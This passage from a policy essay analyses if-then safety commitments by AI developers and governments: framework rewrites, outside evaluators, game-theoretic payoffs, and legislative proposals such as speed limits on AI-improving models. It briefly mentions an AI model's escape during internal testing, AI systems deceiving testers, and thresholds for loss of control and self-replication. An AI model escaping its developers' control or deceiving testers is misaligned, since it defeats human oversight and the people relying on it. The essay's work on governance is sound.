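OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets milder but still useful conditions for relaxing a requirement. The company promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

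The check on overall risk is much weaker. Suppose three companies have similar models, any of which could help an attacker. If two release theirs without safeguards, the third can truthfully say that doing the same would add almost no risk, since an attacker can already use either of the others. But each company can make this argument about the other two. If all three act on it, all three models end up unprotected, even though each company judges that it has not meaningfully increased the risk.

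### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI had already removed a trigger once. Its first framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, with a Critical level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The company dropped the category in the April 2025 version because it thought persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and thought OpenAI still needed its own response, even if a wider social response was needed too. Karnofsky also listed persuasion as a possible tripwire, but was unsure what the response should be. OpenAI may have been right to drop a trigger with no clear response, but a company could delete any trigger to avoid meeting it.

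The next rewrite came at a more sensitive time. In August 2026, eleven days after first warning that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI explained that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The Hugging Face break-in also influenced the decision. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because staff had underestimated what it could do.

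OpenAI began to rewrite the rule just as a model was about to break it, so a sceptic could suspect the company of trying to escape its commitment. But on 1 September OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework, when it could have waited for a new one with a higher bar, and this counts against that suspicion. OpenAI's stated reason for the rewrite is also believable, because the existing rules deal largely with release and are a poor fit for an escape during internal testing.

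OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning its safety guidelines for training, and in November it described its current safeguards at length without replacing the framework. In May the company published a separate document for legal purposes, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for that document and as covering practices that go beyond the law. So for more than three months the company's main commitment has been one it has publicly called out of date. Outsiders don't know whether the new text will still call for a halt after a Critical finding. OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt by stating that every existing trigger and response would stay in force until the replacement appeared.

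### Asking what people would have said in 2020

Some critics think that companies have been loosening their standards for years without writing anything down, because people get used to each new capability. The forum post that proposed retroactive if-then commitments recommends that developers ask what they would have promised in 2020, and then behave as if they had promised it. On that basis, the post calls for companies to pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

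The question is a good way to notice drift. Someone who would have been horrified in 2020 by an AI system that deceived its testers, but is now unconcerned, should be able to say what they have learned since. They may have learned that the deception was clumsy and easy to catch, or that it appeared only in artificial tests. If they can't name anything, they have probably just got used to such behavior.

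It is much weaker as a reason to pause. Besides the problem of hindsight noted earlier, nobody knows whether people in 2020 would have agreed to the response, which is half of any if-then commitment. A pause "until safety researchers agree" might also never end. The post argues that it hardly matters whether models have strictly met the conditions, since a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous. But then the potential danger is the whole reason to stop, and the imaginary promise adds nothing to it.

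Companies have published real commitments, and Anthropic has changed its mind about one of its own. Its 2023 policy had a trigger for autonomous replication, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company made this a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but no longer automatically required ASL-3 safeguards. It had decided that the capability, at the level it first had in mind, did not warrant them. One can argue about whether its reasons were good.

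The retroactive test might therefore be more useful if, for two or three years after changing a trigger, a developer published a verdict on each new model under both the old wording and the new. Anthropic, for example, would have to say whether Mythos 5.2 could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which was a trigger until February 2026. A "yes" would show readers how much the rewrite had changed. The company would have to explain why a capability that once called for a special safety argument no longer did, but it would not have to do anything else.

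Karnofsky would probably resist treating the old wording as a benchmark, because he wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is worse. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes nearly the opposite view and would like companies to honour a threshold even when a model crosses it on a technicality and seems harmless. He expects that they will instead change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He doesn't think they are simply cheating, because he also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short of the threshold.

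Honouring every bad threshold would be expensive, and companies would learn to write vague ones. But under Karnofsky's rule, outsiders have to judge the merits when the company has most of the evidence and a great deal of money at stake. It seems fairer to let developers loosen a commitment but put the burden of proof on them.

### Remedies and their limits

People outside the company have less reason to fear a positive finding, but so far they have only given advice, not made the decision, and they have worked on terms set by the company they were judging. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed one part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They saw only Anthropic's internal version of that part, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for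 its work on AI research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers must still take its word for much of the argument.

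Qualified outsiders are also scarce. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Karnofsky points out that many employees share social circles with their potential reviewers, and could become major donors to the nonprofits that do this work. OpenAI faces the same problem. In November it began bringing in assessors from METR, Apollo Research and other groups, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes. Even a fully independent reviewer can't settle whether a vague trigger has been met. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers were as unsure as Anthropic's about how to combine it.

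Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. A commitment could instead require 90 days' notice for any change that loosens a trigger or a safeguard, and let stricter changes take effect at once. Under that rule, the narrower security standard of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect too late to apply to Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic would have had to judge its mid-July 2026 models by the April definition.

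Ninety days is a long time when new models arrive every few months, and a developer would sometimes have to follow a rule that everyone agreed was mistaken. The developer could also avoid the wait by announcing loosening changes well before it needed them. Someone would also have to decide which changes loosen the policy. Version 3.4 both tightened and loosened the policy, since Anthropic had to disclose its redactions but could show the full report to fewer staff. It would be simpler to forbid changes to a trigger while the company is assessing a model against it, but a company that is always assessing some model would then need a way to make urgent corrections.

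Anthropic publishes its reasons for revisions in a change log that is better than most, and the entry on the July revision explains the hard case clearly enough for a reader to disagree with it. But clever people can find a reason for almost any change. Reasons are more informative when the company also makes a claim that could be proved wrong, such as a prediction of what would happen if it kept the old rule, or a verdict under the old wording.

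One way to protect a commitment is to have it judged by people who would not lose out by keeping it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company does next. The officer also interprets the policy, and the two of them propose changes to it, which the board must approve after consulting the trust. The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on how dangerous competitors' models already are. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

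A company could instead give the verdict to a small group that reports to the board and whose pay doesn't depend on product launches or the share price. Its members would still work alongside people whose shares would fall in value after a pause. If an unnecessary pause wouldn't hurt the members at all but a missed danger could ruin their reputations, they might raise alarms too readily. Staff outside the group can act as a further check. Anthropic shows its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns.

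A company could also separate the finding on whether a model has met the trigger from the decision about how to respond. The assessors would publish the finding, and managers could not change it. Managers could refuse to carry out the agreed response only after a board vote and in a signed public statement of their reasons. They would then have less reason to pressure the assessors, because they could proceed openly despite the finding. This would not stop a company willing to sign such a statement, and under a voluntary policy its only penalty would be embarrassment.

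## Extending the commitment to rival companies and governments

A developer could keep its commitment and still fail to protect anyone. If it withholds a model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and a rival releases a similar one, the novice will use the rival's. The developer then has to persuade its rivals or their governments to act, and the evidence it acted on may be too weak to convince them.

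Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached its higher triggers, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. By February 2026 it had only "a weak external case" for joint action. It added that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that governments were not stepping in merely because models had crossed thresholds.

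In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) attributes the failure to a mistaken assumption about the evidence. He now thinks it was wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that models would cross early enough to stop companies from imposing significant risk, but late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance. Nine months after tightening the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still lacked the evidence for such a campaign.

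### When a shared trigger changes the choice

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that may have a dangerous capability, and neither has adequate safeguards. Each can pause or continue. A company that pauses loses 10, in any unit. If only one company pauses, it also loses 30 in business to the other. Each company that continues adds 20 to both companies' expected losses, whether from lawsuits, a public backlash or the catastrophe itself.

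| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: −10, B: −10 | A: −60, B: +10 |
| **A continues** | A: +10, B: −60 | A: −40, B: −40 |

Each company is better off by 20 if it continues, whatever the other does. So both continue and end up at −40, although both would have preferred −10. A shared trigger can resolve this prisoner's dilemma if the penalty for breaking the agreement exceeds the 20 a company would gain. If a breach had only an even chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

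A shared trigger changes the companies' choices only if the expected loss from each company that continues is between 5 and 40. Below 5, both companies would rather race together than pause together, and above 40, each would pause whatever the other did.

Test results matter because the expected loss is the probability that the models have the capability, multiplied by the loss if they do. If that loss is 50, the range from 5 to 40 corresponds to probabilities from 10 to 80 percent. Suppose that after seeing the same ambiguous test results, A puts the probability at 40 percent and B puts it at 4 percent. B's expected loss is then 2, so it prefers a joint race (−4) to a joint pause (−10). Only a penalty above 38 would keep B in the agreement.

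B might still have signed a year earlier. A joint pause would leave B worse off by 6 than a joint race, but if B thought at the time that the trigger had a one-in-20 chance of ever applying, its expected loss from signing was 0.3. Sceptics can therefore agree to a trigger in advance because they doubt it will apply. For the same reason, their signatures are worth little without enforcement, since they will want to get out when results are ambiguous.

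Karnofsky's post addresses the worry that Anthropic, by dropping its promise to pause, signalled that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He doubts that the situation has that structure. His other remarks suggest that this is because he expects rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity and sees little political appetite for assuming that AI is dangerous until proven safe. Rivals like that resemble B at 4 percent. A promise to cooperate would gain nothing from them, because they are not waiting for a partner to cooperate with.

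One reader of Karnofsky's post objected to this argument's division of developers into cautious and incautious ones. The reader pointed out that caution is something a company does, so a careful company that speeds up to match a careless one has stopped being careful. That seems right, and it means each company's guess about how its rivals will behave can help bring that behavior about. By November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for shared limits, which suggests that at least these two would prefer a joint slowdown but is weaker evidence about the companies that were not asking.

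The table also leaves out people who own no part of either company. They would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, and they may want both companies to pause even when neither wants to. An agreement between companies can't solve that problem, but a law might.

Reputation can partly replace a penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, a reputational gain of more than 20 would make A pause alone. Amodei has a stake in this account, but other companies did copy Anthropic's framework, and some copied its classifiers. Copying those was a fairly small sacrifice, but a long pause would be a far larger one, and a better choice of recruits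 is unlikely to make up for it.

### Seoul, Brussels and the American states

The broadest agreement so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, two firms from the United Arab Emirates and most of the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. When they signed, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had set out thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

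The Seoul text has most of the parts of an if-then commitment. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models are. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. But the companies don't share a common set of thresholds. Each writes its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company may define its thresholds by capability, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. Two rivals could therefore both comply even if one stopped at a point where the other continued. The text also names no penalty for breaking the commitment.

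Later rules gave these company documents legal weight. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act all require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on such risks and that the EU code expects "Safety and Security Reports". The AI Act has one trigger of its own, the compute threshold described earlier. Models that cross it are presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings a set of duties but does not trigger a particular safeguard.

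| | Who defines the trigger | Who judges it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company, with some advice from governments | Each company | Its own safeguards, or no development or deployment |
| EU code of practice | Each company, in its framework | The company in the first instance, with reports on its reasoning | No further development, sale or use unless the risk is acceptable |
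| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Each company, in its framework | The company in the first instance | Whatever the framework promises |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a pause. Karnofsky wrote that no regulation was close to demanding specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. A reader replied by quoting Measure 4.2 of the code, which lets companies proceed only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The reader was right that this creates a duty to stop. But by the reader's own account, a company determines acceptability with the same methods it uses in its voluntary policy. The code therefore leaves developers largely free to decide when they must stop, and Karnofsky was right that it demands no specific safeguard.

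The same reader described the two state laws as requiring developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei grouped them with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation and argued that it was time for more binding rules. None of these descriptions mentions a capability chosen by the legislature or a safeguard that capability would require. The laws seem to make a company's commitments legally binding without specifying what those commitments must be.

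A company that finds its framework too strict can presumably revise it and then comply with the new version. The reader pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to change its policy so that following it no longer meant being bound by the old commitments, and asked what kind of law would have prevented this. A law requiring someone outside the company to approve the change probably would have. Anthropic also keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so the document that the law enforces need not contain its most demanding goals.

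A 2024 essay in Transformer described three options: companies could make commitments voluntarily, governments could require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments could write the commitments themselves. California's vetoed SB 1047 took the second approach. The essay also favoured it, arguing that it was premature to put particular triggers into law when nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them or what to do about them. But the essay also warned against waiting until a model crossed a tripwire and then spending another 24 months on legislation. New models come out every few months, so a law that took two years to pass would be regulating models several generations old.

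### Binding governments as well

Under some proposals, governments would decide their own responses in advance. The best known is a "blueprint" that a group of academics proposed in 2024, a version of which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2025. Its central idea, as quoted in Transformer, is a design that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to "candidate policy responses". The conditions could be model capabilities or demonstrated harms.

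A condition based on demonstrated harm would be much easier to establish, but it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe. It would work better for smaller warnings, such as the first confirmed case of a criminal getting real help with a pathogen from an AI. A bigger weakness is that a "candidate" response is only something a government might do, so a government could adopt the whole map without committing to any action. The map would still save time, because officials would already know their options. To make it an if-then commitment, a legislature would have to pass the response in advance, so that the only thing left to decide later would be whether the condition had been met.

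Anthropic's February 2026 roadmap included a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", meaning policies that become stricter as the risk increases. This applies the company-level ladder of safeguards to government policy. It needs a rule for when to move from one rung to the next, because otherwise each step would require a new political fight.

At the time, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own reasoning implied it should. If a company can't act safely because its rivals won't, and only strong rules can bind the rivals, it should campaign for strong rules. Anthropic partly answered this criticism in June, when it published a framework for federal regulation. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons,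 loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei said that even more aggressive rules might be needed if AI became more of a threat. This is the idea behind the ladder Anthropic had promised, though the framework may not have been that ladder.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the main duties. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the rules taking effect, each developer would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing lenient ones. The government could block risky models.

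OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan left thresholds to be defined and institutions to be built to assess them, with much of that work falling to policymakers. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse it. An evaluator without that power can establish that a model has met a trigger, but someone else must then decide whether to act, and that decision may depend on whether the evaluator's proof was good enough.

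### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive called for limits on advanced AI that would apply to more than one company.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI favours perplexity as a shared measure and thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Requiring companies to show this at each step puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a rule-out standard should. But OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who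 would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one did not.

OpenAI says companies need shared rules so that the careful ones aren't left behind, and that its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". In the payoff table, it is asking to move from the bottom right to the top left. But without an enforcer, each company would still gain 20 by continuing.

Amodei's essay of the same day proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that companies would have to assess every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use, and that a government agency, or testers it licensed, could then block a training run as well as a release. In September Amodei considered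 two ways to control the pace: capping the computing power used to improve AI, and blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

This is an if-then commitment with a public enforcer, and Parekh calls it close to a licence to train. The agency would still have to choose the thresholds, so it would face the wording problems described in earlier sections.

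The speed limit avoids many of them. It would bar companies from using a new frontier model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. The waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, so nobody would have to prove that a model is dangerous. People could still argue about which work counts as improving future models, but not about whether the waiting period had begun.

Anthropic has begun applying this rule to itself, with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a general rule. If a company produced a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of its research for about a sixth of the time, while a 90-day wait would keep its research a full generation behind. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests roughly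 nine months, which would keep that company's research three generations behind.

Anthropic accepts 14 days on its own but says everyone should accept 60 together, a rare case where the difference between the two can be measured. Amodei says the period may grow. A reader of Karnofsky's post had warned that a company which recommends safeguards it doesn't follow is like a meat-eater preaching veganism. Anthropic now follows at least part of what it recommends, and it has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

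Britain's proposal is the least specific of the three but could reach the most countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. According to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026), Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

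| | OpenAI | Amodei | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A series of capability limits, with no numbers yet | Capability thresholds that an agency would set, and a waiting period for every new frontier model | No capability threshold announced |
| Judge | Not named | A government agency or testers it licenses | Independent checkers, still to be arranged |
| Response | Proof of enough safeguards before going further | The agency may block a release or a training run | Human intervention and reports of incidents |

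Governments find it easy to agree that humans should stay in control because the principle commits them to little. A rule that required a country to halt its best company's training run would be harder to agree on. Incident reporting may be the most useful part of the compact for now, since a shared record could give governments evidence that doesn't come from one company's private tests.

*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, offers a more exact trigger. It proposes a halt once METR finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. The post admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary but defends having a concrete commitment anyway. An outside body would do the measuring, which settles a question that OpenAI leaves open. But test results for tasks that long would be slow to collect and depend heavily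 on the choice of tasks, so people at METR would still argue over the evidence.

None of this is close to becoming American law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled. It may move after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House could resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A federal law also wouldn't bind developers in China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a general halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and any American trigger that requires a long pause will meet the same objection.

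### Who has to prove what

A government that has agreed to a trigger may still hesitate when a model meets it. The company might say the tests were too easy, ministers might hear that a pause would hand the lead to a foreign rival, and officials might ask for conclusive evidence before they act, which the commitment was supposed to avoid. This seems most likely under a blueprint or an international compact, where the government must still pass a law or issue an order after the trigger is met. The vaccine contracts of 2009 took effect without any such step, so governments that might have hesitated had already bought the vaccine.

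The best reply is that a statute can put the burden of proof on the developer. The model in the earlier example had a 37 percent chance of having the dangerous capability after passing the quick tests. On that evidence, an agency that had to show the model was probably dangerous could not block it, but a developer that had to show the chance was below 5 percent could not release it. Amodei's comparison with aviation depends on the second arrangement. A manufacturer has to get a new aircraft through technical tests before it carries passengers, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it would crash.

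Moving the burden of proof from the agency to the company also means the company no longer gains from delay. If it withholds data, disputes the test design or takes its time, its own model stays off the market until it has proved the model safe.

But the developer's burden might be impossible to meet. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If so, a law that demanded such proof would in effect ban those systems until the science improved. Some people would welcome that. Legislators who did not would notice it while drafting, and would either weaken the standard or let the agency define "adequate". The dispute about proof would still happen, but before the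 trigger was met, when less money was at stake on any one model.

The quick tests produce many false alarms, so a strict burden would also be hard to defend when the response is as costly as halting training. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that the government cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret, and that process will need its own standard of evidence.

A legislature could assign the burden of proof according to how disruptive the response would be. The developer would have to show that a model was safe enough to release. A training run would stop automatically for 90 days when a model met a named test, and the agency would need stronger evidence to extend the halt. The developer would have to cooperate with the agency's tests, and any delay it caused would be added to the 90 days. The agency might still fail to find stronger evidence, as Anthropic did after its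 laboratory trial. Training would then resume without anyone being sure whether it was safe.

A government can also repeal its own law or decline to enforce it. Repeal takes a public vote and is usually slower than a company's revision of its own policy. Declining to enforce is easier, particularly for an agency whose leaders answer to a president who opposes the rule. Amodei proposes letting states go further than federal law, which would give some protection because California could still enforce its own law if a federal agency did not enforce the federal one.
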